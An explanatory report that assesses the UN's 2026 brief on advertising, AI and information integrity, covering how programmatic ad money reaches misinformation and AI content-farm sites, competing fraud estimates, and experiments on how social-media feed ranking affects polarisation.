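# The UN's 2026 brief on advertising, AI and misinformation

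## What the brief says and who wrote it

The United Nations' *Strengthening Information Integrity* (2026) is a 32-page policy paper on advertising, AI and the reliability of online information. The UN's Department of Global Communications, which runs the organisation's public information work, wrote it with the Conscious Advertising Network, a UK-based association of advertisers, agencies and campaign groups. Advertising pays for much of what people read and watch online, including most social media and a large part of the news. *Strengthening Information Integrity* argues that advertising also funds false information, often without the advertiser's knowledge, and that AI is making the problem worse. It also argues that advertisers could use their spending to force a change.

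The brief's cover gives only the month, April 2026. UN News reported a Wednesday launch in *AI in advertising risks fuelling information crisis, UN warns*, and the copy of that story in Global Issues, *AI in advertising risks fuelling misinformation crisis, UN warns* (2026), gives the date as 29 April. Accounts that place the brief in May are therefore wrong.

### The authors and their standing

The brief is the second in a series by the department's Information Integrity Team. The first, *Strengthening Information Integrity* (September 2025), laid out general concepts and the UN's 3R method (research, risk assessment and response) for handling information risks.

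The brief's recommendations are not binding. Member states do not vote on issue briefs, and the 2024 Global Principles for Information Integrity, on which the series is based, are also voluntary. The UN urges governments and companies to adopt the principles but cannot force them to. The brief's closest claim to state backing is a case study of the Belém Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change, which more than 20 countries initially signed at COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. The brief presents the declaration as a signal that responsible advertising is "now a matter of international policy". That reading is generous, since the declaration concerns climate information and 20-odd countries make up about a tenth of the UN's membership. Voluntary standards may still suit the UN best. United Nations University (2026), its research arm, calls a broad UN regime for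 policing truth neither desirable nor realistic, and sees the UN's advantage in building standards and convening coalitions.

Harriet Kingaby and Jake Dubbins, of the agency Media Bounty, founded the Conscious Advertising Network in 2018, according to The Marketing Society's *Harriet Kingaby*. The network has over 200 members. Its stated purpose, according to a ProcureCon Marketing listing, is to "break the economic link between advertising and the harmful content that divides communities". The brief's authors include Kingaby and Charlotte Scaddan, the UN's Senior Adviser on Information Integrity, according to *Follow the Money*, the network's notice for a webinar on 20 May.

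The Conscious Advertising Network has a stake in what the brief recommends. It campaigns for new transparency rules in advertising and launched its Policy Platform, a programme of demands, at an event called *Transparency and Accountability in the age of the rage machine*. The brief's definition of "object-level transparency" comes from that platform. The term means records that tie each sum spent to the exact post, page or AI output that carried the ad. The brief recommends that advertisers demand such records and that governments make them compulsory, and it cites the network's own Guiding Principles as an example of good practice. Membership is free, so the network earns no fees from new members, and a campaigner's argument may be right. But the UN's name on the cover is not independent support for the network's programme, which has to be judged on the evidence.

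### Information integrity, misinformation and disinformation

The United Nations uses "information integrity" to describe a whole system in which reliable and accurate information is available to all and people can use it to take part in public life, make decisions and exercise their rights. UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, still uses the term more narrowly, to mean the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information itself.

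The wider definition includes freedom of expression, so restrictions on the press count as a threat alongside disinformation and hate speech, and a measure that reduced them by silencing lawful speech would fail the UN's own test. Information integrity can also decline without anyone lying, for instance when a town loses its only newspaper.

The United Nations' *Countering Disinformation* distinguishes misinformation, which is inaccurate information that people spread by accident, from disinformation, which they spread to deceive and do serious harm. The UN concedes that no definition of disinformation is universally accepted. Advertising makes the distinction harder to apply, because someone who runs a website of machine-written stories for the ad income may not care whether the stories are true. That person is hardly acting in good faith but may not intend harm, and so falls somewhere between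 the two definitions. The site can earn ad money whatever the person's intent. "Information crisis", the wording in the brief's title, therefore describes its subject better than "misinformation crisis", the wording in the Global Issues headline.

### The Global Principles and the five risks

The brief takes its framework from the Global Principles, which the United Nations (2024) released on 24 June 2024 after consultations with governments, companies, the media and civil society. The five principles come with recommendations for groups ranging from technology companies to States. The 2026 brief pairs each principle with a risk to advertisers.

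| Global Principle | What it aims at | Paired risk in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Societal trust and resilience | Communities that can withstand manipulation and disruption | The investment gap: AI companies have yet to find profitable business models, and some turn to advertising |
| Healthy incentives | Business models that do not reward falsehood and hate | Brand safety: the tools meant to keep ads away from harmful content let some of it through |
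| Public empowerment | People who have the skills to judge information and control over their own data | Unstable information infrastructure: society comes to depend on a few AI companies and their data centres |
| Independent, free and pluralistic media | A range of trustworthy news sources | The collapsing open web: AI summaries take readers, and so ad income, from publishers |
| Transparency and research | Openness about how information systems work | Systemic opacity: nobody outside can trace what automated systems buy |

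Some pairings are more closely linked than others. Brand safety and opacity follow directly from the 2024 text, which already included the complaint that technology companies had designed digital advertising to be "complex and opaque". The argument about the investment gap takes more steps. AI companies have raised large sums and need revenue, so advertisers who buy space in a chatbot help to pay for its design, including features that critics consider addictive or manipulative. The brief then turns to social unrest and cites an International Monetary Fund finding that GDP stays around 1.5 per cent lower after major protests. That figure measures the cost of protests but does not show that online falsehoods, let alone advertising, set them off, and the path from chatbot ads to a weaker economy remains conjecture.

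The infrastructure risk is real, but advertisers can do little about it. According to the brief, the United States has about 45 per cent of the world's data centres and Europe another 15 per cent, and AI investment may be a speculative bubble.

*A Trillion Dollars in Leverage*, a summary by the campaign coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), gives a different list of five risks under its own headings, such as "financing disinformation and hate" and "growing governance gaps".

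### The argument

Reduced to its steps, the case runs as follows.

1. Advertising funds online content, good and bad. It is the main source of income for the digital information system.
2. Payment follows attention. The longer people look at a screen, the more ads a platform can show them, so platforms promote whatever holds people's attention, accurate or not.
3. Buyers cannot see where their money goes. It passes through a string of intermediaries, and advertisers rarely get a full account of where their ads appeared or what they cost.
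4. AI enlarges all three effects. It produces content cheaply, opens new places for ads (the brief calls them AI surfaces, such as a chatbot's answer) and hands buying decisions to software that is hard to audit.
5. Advertisers lose money by it, through fraud, waste and the falling trust of the people they want to reach.
6. Advertisers should therefore make safeguards a condition of their spending.

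Scaddan stated the first step of the argument to UN News: "Advertising funds the systems that help shape what people see, trust and believe." Kingaby addressed the commercial step, warning that brands rushing to adopt AI risk "undermining the very environments their marketing depends on".

The brief takes its estimate of worldwide advertising revenue in 2025, $1.14 trillion excluding US political advertising, from WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP. The figure covers television, radio and other media as well as the internet, so it overstates spending on online advertising. It is also out of date. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts the 2026 total at $1.3 trillion, after growth of 8.9 per cent, which implies that the firm has since raised its 2025 figure as well. The money comes from many buyers, but the selling side is far more concentrated.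 Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the three largest sellers outside China, control 57.6 per cent of the market.

Company accounts and audits can largely settle two questions about how the market works: whether advertising funds online content, and whether buyers can see where their advertising goes. The claims about attention, AI and advertisers' losses are about cause and effect, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

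The claim about attention has two parts. The first, that more viewing time brings in more ad revenue, is almost a matter of arithmetic. The second is that pursuing viewing time leads platforms to spread more false or divisive material. Researchers can test this second part by changing how a feed ranks posts for some users and comparing what those users see with what everyone else sees.

The brief's claim about AI combines several claims that can be tested separately. Researchers could count machine-written websites and the ads they carry, compare publishers' traffic before and after AI summaries arrived, and check whether automated buying leaves advertisers with fewer records than they had. The results could easily support some of these claims and not others. The United Nations acknowledges that there are still few studies of advertising beside AI-generated content.

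The brief's argument depends mainly on the claim that advertisers lose money, since without it the brief is only an appeal to conscience. The brief cites an industry analysis that flags 16 to 17 per cent of programmatic ad transactions (automated purchases, usually by auction as a page loads) as fraudulent. It also reports that transparency practices can bring "double-digit percentage improvements" in the return on ad spending, and credits this to Ebiquity, a consultancy that advises advertisers on their media spending and so has a commercial interest in the finding. Both findings may well be right, but neither quite proves the claim. A company could recover money from fraudsters and hidden fees while its ads still appeared next to false stories on sites with real readers. The full claim needs evidence that ads sell less in unreliable surroundings, or that falling trust in a platform makes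 advertising on it less effective.

*Profit Ability 2*, a 2024 study published by Thinkbox, the marketing body for British commercial television, found that traditional television gave the best returns and that heavy spending on paid social media gave declining ones. The market has moved the other way. WPP Media expects social media advertising to keep growing while traditional television levels off, and attributes the overall boom to "performance-driven results". WPP Media makes money from buying ads, so it has its own reasons for optimism. Still, if the brief is right about advertisers' losses, they are making a very large mistake and adding to it every year. They may be slow to learn because they cannot see what they bought. It is also possible that the ads work and that the harm falls on everyone except the advertiser. In that case the commercial argument for safeguards would be much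 weaker, though the moral argument would still hold.

The final step is a recommendation that advertisers attach conditions to their spending, which data alone cannot prove. But it depends on another causal claim, that platforms and AI companies would change their products if advertisers insisted. The brief bases this claim mostly on the companies' dependence on advertisers. AI companies need revenue and some have chosen to carry ads, so advertisers have "significant leverage" over how those companies design their products.

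### What the authors ask for

The United Nations asks advertisers to:

- require AI and advertising-technology companies to open the whole supply chain to checking, down to object-level records, with independent audits of the exchanges that sell the space;
- require the makers of AI buying agents to leave an auditable trail of each decision;
- require disclosure of any AI output that earns ad money, including whether payment influenced it and a snapshot of what stood beside the ad;
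- favour outlets and AI tools with strong safeguards, and exclude made-for-advertising sites (cheap pages that exist to attract clicks and show ads), unverified AI interfaces and placements with a record of fraud;
- set up funds for journalism, separate from ordinary ad buying and lasting several years;
- support public policy on AI labelling and on payment for creators and publishers;
- manage information risks by the 3R method, under the eye of the board or senior executives.

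It asks governments to:

- endorse the Global Principles and the Belém Declaration, and bring their policy on AI and advertising into line with the principles;
- make object-level transparency enforceable, while limiting the personal data involved;
- provide for independent, published assessments of large advertising systems and of the generative AI models that advertisers use;
- set standards for machine-readable labels on AI-generated media, and keep people involved in decisions about what ads contain and where they run;
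- create public registers of AI advertising systems and searchable libraries of the ads that appear on AI surfaces.

Much of the brief's list for advertisers predates the current wave of AI products. In 2024 the United Nations told advertisers to demand detailed placement data and "end-to-end validation" of the supply chain. The 2026 brief also repeats the earlier request for audits of ad exchanges almost word for word. The additions concern AI: the decision trail for buying agents, the snapshot of the chatbot's answer, and the disclosure of paid influence on what a model generates.

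The 2026 brief drops the 2024 text's call for business models that do not rely on targeted programmatic advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. The 2024 text also predicted that technology companies would be unlikely to give up their current models readily, and the 2026 brief quotes that prediction at the start of its requests to advertisers. Those requests would leave the tracking-based model in place and make it easier to inspect.

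## How advertising money reaches false and machine-written websites

In programmatic advertising, a company usually pays to reach a certain kind of person rather than picking the websites that carry its ads. Software places the ads on whatever pages those people visit, including sites that publish false stories.

### From the brand to the page

A shoe company with $100,000 to spend, for example, gives the budget to a media agency, a firm that buys ad space for advertisers. The agency chooses the audience (such as runners under 40), the maximum price and the exclusion list of sites where the ads may not appear. It enters these instructions into a demand-side platform, the software that buys the ad space.

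When a runner opens a web page, the website's supply-side platform, the software that sells its ad space, sends an ad exchange the page's address, a description of the ad slot and any data it holds on the visitor. The exchange passes this information to many demand-side platforms at once. Each works out what the view is worth to its clients and makes a bid, and the winner's ad appears. The auction takes a fraction of a second, and nobody at the shoe company or the agency looks at the page.

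Every intermediary charges a fee. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a trade body for large US advertisers, publishes these fees each quarter. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) draws on records from 66 advertisers that spent $160 million in the first three months of 2026. It divides the advertisers into a better and a worse half by the share of their spending that bought ads of acceptable quality. Each range below runs from one half's average to the other's.

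| Step | What it decides | Share of the money | What the advertiser cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media agency | Audience, price limits, excluded sites | Outside the ANA's figures | Whether the agency gains by favouring certain sellers |
| Demand-side platform | Which views to bid for, and how much | 6.6–8.2% for the platform, 3.4–5.0% for data, 4.3–4.5% in other charges | Why the software preferred one page to another |
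| Exchange and supply-side platform (often one company) | Which sites may sell, and which buyers hear of each slot | 11.8–12.8% | How many resellers handled the slot on the way |
| Publisher | What is on the page and how many ads surround it | Receives 70.5–72.9% | Whether the page is the one the seller declared |

By the ANA's figures, publishers receive a little over $70,000 of the shoe company's $100,000. They actually receive less, because the ANA leaves out agency fees and the cost of the software that delivers the ads.

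Every auction produces a log that could help fill much of the last column, but the logs belong to the suppliers. By early 2026, 86 advertisers had asked for their logs, and 66 of them had obtained the logs with permission to use them in the ANA's benchmark.

### How sites disguise what they sell

A demand-side platform bids on the web address that the seller declares, which can be false. A junk site could once easily pass off its ad space as a famous newspaper's. The industry responded with two public files: ads.txt, where a publisher lists the companies allowed to sell its space, and sellers.json, where an exchange lists the owner of each seller account. Buyers can check one file against the other.

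Pooling, in which several websites sell ad space through a single seller account, lets sites get around the check. There is often a good reason for it, such as a media group owning many titles. But a site with a bad reputation can also share an account with unrelated, respectable sites, so the buyer sees an account that looks clean. Yash Vekaria, Rishab Nithyanand and Zubair Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory Is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, found misinformation sites selling space to reputable brands in this way. A few major exchanges accounted for a disproportionate share of the pools.

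Labels can also be wrong by accident. The US newspaper group Gannett labelled ad space on USA Today as space on its local papers, and the reverse. An analyst interviewed in MarTech's *Is there any incentive to crack down on programmatic ad fraud?* thinks this was a mistake, because a fraudster would only have labelled cheap space as expensive space. The analyst says no exchange, agency or fraud-detection company noticed until the Wall Street Journal reported it. If they missed the error at one of the country's largest newspaper groups, they could easily miss one at an obscure site.

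### Why brands do not notice

An advertising campaign typically spends very little on any one website. The average programmatic campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to a 2023 figure from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) cited in NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in advertisers worrying about where their ads appear.

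If the shoe company's $100,000 were spread evenly over 44,000 sites, each would get about $2.27 before fees. That would buy roughly 500 views at $4.42 per thousand, the average price the ANA recorded in early 2026. A manager with a list of 44,000 placements has no reason to check one that cost $2. But the site sells to many brands, and a thousand such campaigns would bring in about $2,270, or some $1,650 after intermediaries take 27 per cent. Spending in real campaigns is much less even, and an obscure site may get only pennies from each brand.

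A big advertiser can become a misinformation site's largest source of advertising money without meaning to. NewsGuard reported that in one year the insurer Geico was the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Russian government propaganda site.

In *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash* (Nature, 2024), Ahmad, Sen, Eesley and colleagues studied how common advertising was on misinformation sites. They combined website ratings with records of the ads that ran on several thousand sites between 2019 and 2021. About three-quarters of the misinformation sites carried ads, from companies in many industries. Companies that used automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to appear on misinformation sites as companies that did not. Some of that gap may exist because heavy users of these platforms also advertise more.

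The researchers then tested whether customers mind. They let people choose between companies' gift cards and told some of them that their preferred company advertised on misinformation sites. A significant number switched to another card. In a separate survey of managers, most did not know that their company's ads ran on such sites, and most wanted to avoid it. These findings only partly support the UN's commercial argument, because customers punish companies only once they know about the ads, and hardly anyone tells them outside an experiment.

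These data predate ChatGPT and the industry's later crackdown on junk sites. The closest recent measurement is more reassuring, with ANA (2025) finding that 99.1 per cent of spending in its benchmark went to "low-risk environments" in the third quarter of 2025. But brand risk concerns what might embarrass an advertiser, not whether content is false, so an inoffensive page of invented health advice might well count as low-risk.

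### The business of AI content farms

Made-for-advertising sites existed well before generative AI. *Explaining made-for-advertising* (Rijo, 2026) describes how their operators buy visitors cheaply, usually with clickbait ads, and sell those visitors' ad views at auction for more than they paid. They get more views from each visitor by crowding the page with ads, reloading the ads automatically and breaking articles into slideshows. If a visitor costs 2 cents and sees 30 ads in a slideshow, and the site receives $1.50 per thousand ad views, the visit brings in 4.5 cents, for a profit of 2.5 cents. A million such visits would make a profit of $25,000.

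The main remaining cost is content, which AI has made almost free. An AI content farm can publish on hundreds of subjects at once, keep those that attract clicks, and copy the whole site to a new address if an ad exchange bans the old one.

NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 a month. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 5,700 to 7,500 by December. The company uses software from Pangram Labs to flag sites on which a substantial part of the text appears to be machine-written, and its analysts then remove false positives. To be listed, a site must also show strong evidence of publishing without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in articles. It must also be able to pass for the work of human journalists and not clearly disclose its use of AI.

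The list is almost certainly far from complete. Jordaan (2026) reported in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that one investigator had identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone.

Neither count shows how many people visit these sites. Some may have almost no readers, while others are substantial businesses. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI text, plagiarised material and invented writers. An established site has an advantage because readers, search engines and ad exchanges already recognise its name. The owners said their sites received 50 million page views a month. At the ANA's average open-auction price of $3.58 per thousand views, less typical fees, that would bring in about $130,000 a month for every ad slot on the page. The ANA's price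 includes television apps, so a website would probably earn less per slot, though it would have several slots. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the exposé.

Much of what content farms publish is lifestyle and how-to material rather than news. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an advertising-industry body that fights fraud, examined 11,552 domains of what it calls AI slop, low-value material that operators mass-produce with AI to make money. TAG (2026) found mostly parenting tips, recipes, hairstyles, travel, personal finance and how-to guides, along with fabricated viral stories and tales of revenge. A bad recipe does little harm to public debate. The larger harm may be that advertising money spent on these pages is not available to outlets that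 employ reporters.

### Was Channel3Now an AI site?

The United Nations cites Channel3Now as an example of an AI-generated made-for-advertising site that did serious damage. After an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024, the site wrongly identified the attacker as an asylum seeker. The claim spread rapidly, and riots followed.

Channel3Now published the falsehood, but there is little evidence that it was an AI-generated site. The brief's only source on AI junk sites is an MIT Technology Review article from June 2023, more than a year before the attack. In August 2024, BBC News journalists traced several people connected with Channel3Now. One, who claimed to speak for its management, described a commercial crime-news operation with contributors in several countries and called the false report an error.

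The brief may be partly right, because a site with human staff can still publish machine-written text. But the BBC's account suggests that the site was run by people rushing to get clicks, who could have made the same mistake before generative AI existed. Channel3Now is a reasonable example of the harm a site can do by chasing traffic, but not of what AI has added.

### Is more or less money reaching these sites?

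The brief says advertising revenue flows "indiscriminately" to whatever holds attention unless advertisers exercise oversight. The ANA's figures allow a rough check of this claim. *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), released by Fiducia, the technology firm that processes the data, gives the results for the second quarter of 2026. The 2023 figure for made-for-advertising sites comes from Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

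| Period | Intermediaries' fees | Sellers' share | Share buying quality views | Made-for-advertising sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29.0% | 71.0% | 36.0% | about 15% |
| 2024 | 29.8% | 70.2% | 43.9% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 23.7% | 76.3% | 36.3% | 0.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 25.9% | 74.1% | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 27.2% | 72.8% | 45.1% | – |

Publishers, good and bad, now receive about 73 cents of each advertising dollar before agency and ad-serving fees. That is slightly more than in 2023, but the share has fallen for two quarters in a row.

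The stricter "quality" column counts only money spent on ads that a real person could see, that software could measure, and that ran outside made-for-advertising sites. In the second quarter of 2026, 45 cents of each dollar met that test. Fiducia calls this a record in its release, although the ANA had announced 47.1 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, apparently on the same measure. Most of the shortfall has little to do with junk sites. In early 2026 the worse half of advertisers lost 21.4 per cent of their money on ads that nobody could measure and another 16 per cent on ads that nobody could have seen, for instance because they were too far down the page.

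The fall in spending on made-for-advertising sites is much larger, and it weakens the brief's case. In 2023 these sites received around 15 per cent of the money, and AdExchanger's *The ANA Releases Its Second Transparency Report* reported that many marketers did not know the sites existed. Throughout 2025 the share stayed at or below 0.6 per cent. Once large advertisers knew where their money was going, they and their suppliers cut most of this spending within about two years.

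The ANA's sample is favourable because its participants are large companies that volunteered and made the effort to obtain their logs. A small business that relies on default settings may do much worse. Results also vary widely among the participants. Digiday reported that one advertiser was still spending 28.7 per cent of its budget on made-for-advertising sites in the second quarter of 2025.

The share then rose to 1.1 per cent in early 2026. The ANA called this the first meaningful increase and named AI slop as a growing part of the problem. But the number of advertisers supplying data also grew that quarter, from 35 to 66, and the share may have risen because the newcomers were less careful.

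TAG, the ANA and Fiducia measured AI slop directly, using the same quarter's data. By classifying whole domains, they put slop at 2.4 per cent of spending on the open web, meaning websites outside the big platforms. When they examined individual pages instead, with people checking what the software flagged, the share was 1.3 per cent. Some 88 per cent of the slop also counted as made-for-advertising. That overlap makes sense only if the ANA's 1.1 per cent for made-for-advertising sites is a share of a different total. It seems to be, because the ANA's figure includes television and mobile apps, and websites received only 42.3 per cent of the spending. If nearly all the made-for-advertising money went to websites, it was about 2.6 per cent of what advertisers spent there.

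A small share of advertising spending can still support many websites. The ANA's 2023 study found that advertisers could put $22 billion of open-web spending to better use, and AdExchanger put the waste at 25 per cent, which implies a market of about $88 billion. If TAG's range applied to that whole market, AI slop would attract between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion a year before fees. This is a rough extrapolation from a few dozen companies. The share spent on slop also varied widely between advertisers, from 0.11 to 13.84 per cent. At those rates, the shoe company would lose between $110 and $13,840.

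Advertisers surveyed by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, ranked AI slop alongside AI-driven search as their top investment challenge of 2026 (Coats, 2026, *Ad Buyers Now Rank 'AI Slop' A Top Concern, Study Shows*).

### The brief's fraud figures

The brief estimates that 16 to 17 per cent of transactions are fraudulent and that 8.5 per cent of ad impressions (single showings of an ad) worldwide are "invalid traffic". Its only source for both figures is a 2025 article in the trade magazine Adweek, *Why ad fraud rates haven't budged in 15 years*, and it doesn't identify the measuring firm, the sample or the period covered.

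The two figures seem inconsistent. Invalid traffic normally includes fraud as well as harmless activity such as accidental clicks and automated price checks, so its figure should be the larger one. Both can be right only if "transactions" and "impressions" refer to quite different sets of ads.

At least two companies have published figures that match the 8.5 per cent, though neither is a confirmed source. Lunio, which sells protection against invalid traffic, found a rate of 8.51 per cent across 2.7 billion ad clicks between August 2024 and July 2025. The clicks were mostly on search engines and social media, and Lunio had switched off its own protection to record them. If the 8.5 per cent comes from Lunio, "impressions" is a mistake, because Lunio counted clicks. Pixalate, another fraud-protection company, reported 8.5 per cent for websites on phones and tablets in the second quarter of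 2023. That figure covers programmatic ads but leaves out desktop computers, where Pixalate's rate was 12 per cent.

Other estimates differ so much that almost any number could find support.

- The ANA's benchmark had invalid traffic at 0.1 per cent of spending in the second quarter of 2026.
- Pixalate (2025) found 19 per cent on websites, 29 per cent in mobile apps and 18 per cent on internet-connected televisions in the second quarter of 2025.
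- Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) gives 20.64 per cent of 105.7 billion impressions in 2025.
- Anura, also a fraud-detection company, put the rate at 40 per cent by June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026).

The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Part of the gap is probably real, because careful advertisers filter out suspicious traffic before they bid, while fraud-detection companies often count unfiltered traffic. Those companies also sell fraud protection, so they may benefit from high estimates. The ANA's estimate depends on verification tools that can miss bots. Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, found ads reaching bots even where one such tool had already identified the visitor as a bot. Adweek's website was among those showing ads to bots. For a typical large advertiser,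 the ANA's 0.1 per cent is therefore probably too low and Anura's 40 per cent probably too high. The figure of 16 to 17 per cent has no better support than many others in between.

Fraud filters would do little against content farms. TAG found that AI slop had less invalid traffic than ordinary sites, 0.05 per cent against 0.32 per cent, and that slightly more of its ads were visible. Ad-buying software that looks for real visitors and visible ads will tend to rate these pages highly, and more than 70 per cent of the slop was graded as premium. Advertisers also paid more for it, at $7.08 per thousand quality views against $6.15 on clean sites.

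## How social platforms earn from attention and from fraudulent ads

A social platform sells its own ad space, while a content farm has to sell through outside exchanges. The platform also chooses the posts that appear between the ads, so it controls both what people see and which advertisers can reach them. The United Nations argues that pursuing ad revenue distorts both choices.

### How a feed ranks posts

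When someone opens X, the platform collects posts from the accounts that person follows and adds others from strangers. An AI model then predicts how likely the person is to like, reply to or otherwise respond to each post. Each post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions, according to *X algorithm*, the description that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published with the platform's code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code in January 2026 and that Musk promised a new release every four weeks.

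The weights largely decide which posts win. Twitter, as X was then called, first published its formula in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives some of the weights: a like counted half as much as a repost, and a reply 27 times as much. Suppose two posts about a town council compete for the same reader under those weights, with these invented chances of a response:

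| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Repost (weight 1) | Reply (weight 27) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of the council's budget | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 |
| An accusation that the council despises local people | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.58 |

The accusation scores almost three times as high, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it. The higher score comes from replies, which include angry corrections. Accuracy is not part of the score, so the accusation would score the same if it were true.

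X has since changed the weights it uses to rank posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of X's code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second the reader is expected to spend on the post. Twenty-five seconds of expected viewing therefore adds as much to a post's score as a 20 per cent chance of a like. The 2023 formula did not seem to count time spent pausing on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes that omission as a good thing, because people stare at trashy content that they would never share.

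Small gains in viewing time are worth a lot to a large platform. If it shows one ad every 30 seconds and earns $5 per thousand ad views, an extra minute a day from each of 100 million users brings in $1 million a day.

### Does ranking favour divisive posts?

According to the United Nations, polarising content tends to attract more engagement, and platforms therefore design their algorithms to amplify it "regardless of its veracity, reliability or safety". The brief gives no source for this. The word "design" overstates the intent, at least for X, whose model promotes whatever it predicts people will respond to, including plenty of harmless entertainment. Such a system can still favour divisive posts without anyone intending it to.

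Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's choices were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the newest tweets, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread between tweets), and angrier by 0.47 standard deviations.

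Users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose as less worth seeing than those in the newest-first feed. However, asking users what they want is not a simple fix. When the researchers built a feed from tweets that users said they valued, it was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of feed in summer 2023, after Musk had bought the platform. The algorithm showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the newest-first feed did, and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. The loss of news may matter more for information integrity than the extra anger, because newsrooms usually check what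 they publish and activists may not.

The evidence that hostility itself attracts engagement is weaker. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that openly hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The algorithm may therefore spread hostility mostly because it promotes political posts in general.

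These studies support the UN's claim about divisive content, but only for one platform. They do not test the UN's claim about truth, because the researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate. That claim is based on the scoring formula, not on a count of false posts.

### What people see and what they believe

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, switched some users to a newest-first feed. According to results published in 2023, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Related trials that limited reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources also found no effect.

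Later experiments have found small effects. The largest, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on three platforms at once. The table gives feelings towards political parties in degrees, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings between parties | Effect on use |
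|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trial of newest-first feeds | Facebook and Instagram users, up to three months in 2020 | Algorithm off | None detected | Fell |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithm on or off | None detected | Rose with the algorithm on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days in 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 colder with more | No significant change |
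| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, six months in 2024–25 | Five rankings that favoured constructive posts or reliable news | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees narrower | Per day: Facebook down 22 seconds, Reddit down 12, X up 19 |

Piccardi and colleagues had a language model look for eight attitudes in each political post, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Pushing hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent. A week of this changed feelings towards the other party by 2 degrees out of 100, as much as American party hostility ordinarily grows in three years. This is still a small shift, and nobody knows how long it lasted. The experiment also affected people's anger and sadness while they were using X, but not in the survey afterwards.

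The six-month experiment suggests that such effects can last as long as the feed stays different. But Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. The researchers expect a bigger effect if platforms changed the ranking for everyone, because people would have reason to write different posts. This is plausible, but experiments on individual users can't test it.

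Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed opinions on particular issues but not feelings about political parties. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, 25 per cent of those switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on it. The switch also made people more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

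The likely reason is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing after the algorithm was gone. This could explain why the Meta trial found no effect, since its participants had already used an algorithmic feed and could have kept the accounts they found through it. Another possible explanation is that the X users who had chosen the newest-first feed beforehand, only 24 per cent of the total, may be easier to influence in ways the researchers could not measure.

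These experiments are also relevant to the UN's claim that platforms' profits depend on amplifying extreme content. Calmer feeds reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day per user. At the invented ad rates above, Facebook would lose about $370,000 a day for every 100 million users, which gives it a reason not to change. On X, people spent more time with the calmer feeds, so the platform might not lose revenue by adopting them.

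### How many people does false content reach?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that social media is causing an information crisis. Stray and colleagues themselves cite growing evidence that people come across misleading or untrustworthy content relatively rarely, and most users do not encounter it. They chose to add good content to feeds partly because removing bad content might make little difference.

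People who see a lot of false content often seek it out. Research summarised by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites. Early critics had feared that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extremism. If false content mostly reaches a small audience that already wants it, changing how platforms rank content will do little to protect everyone else.

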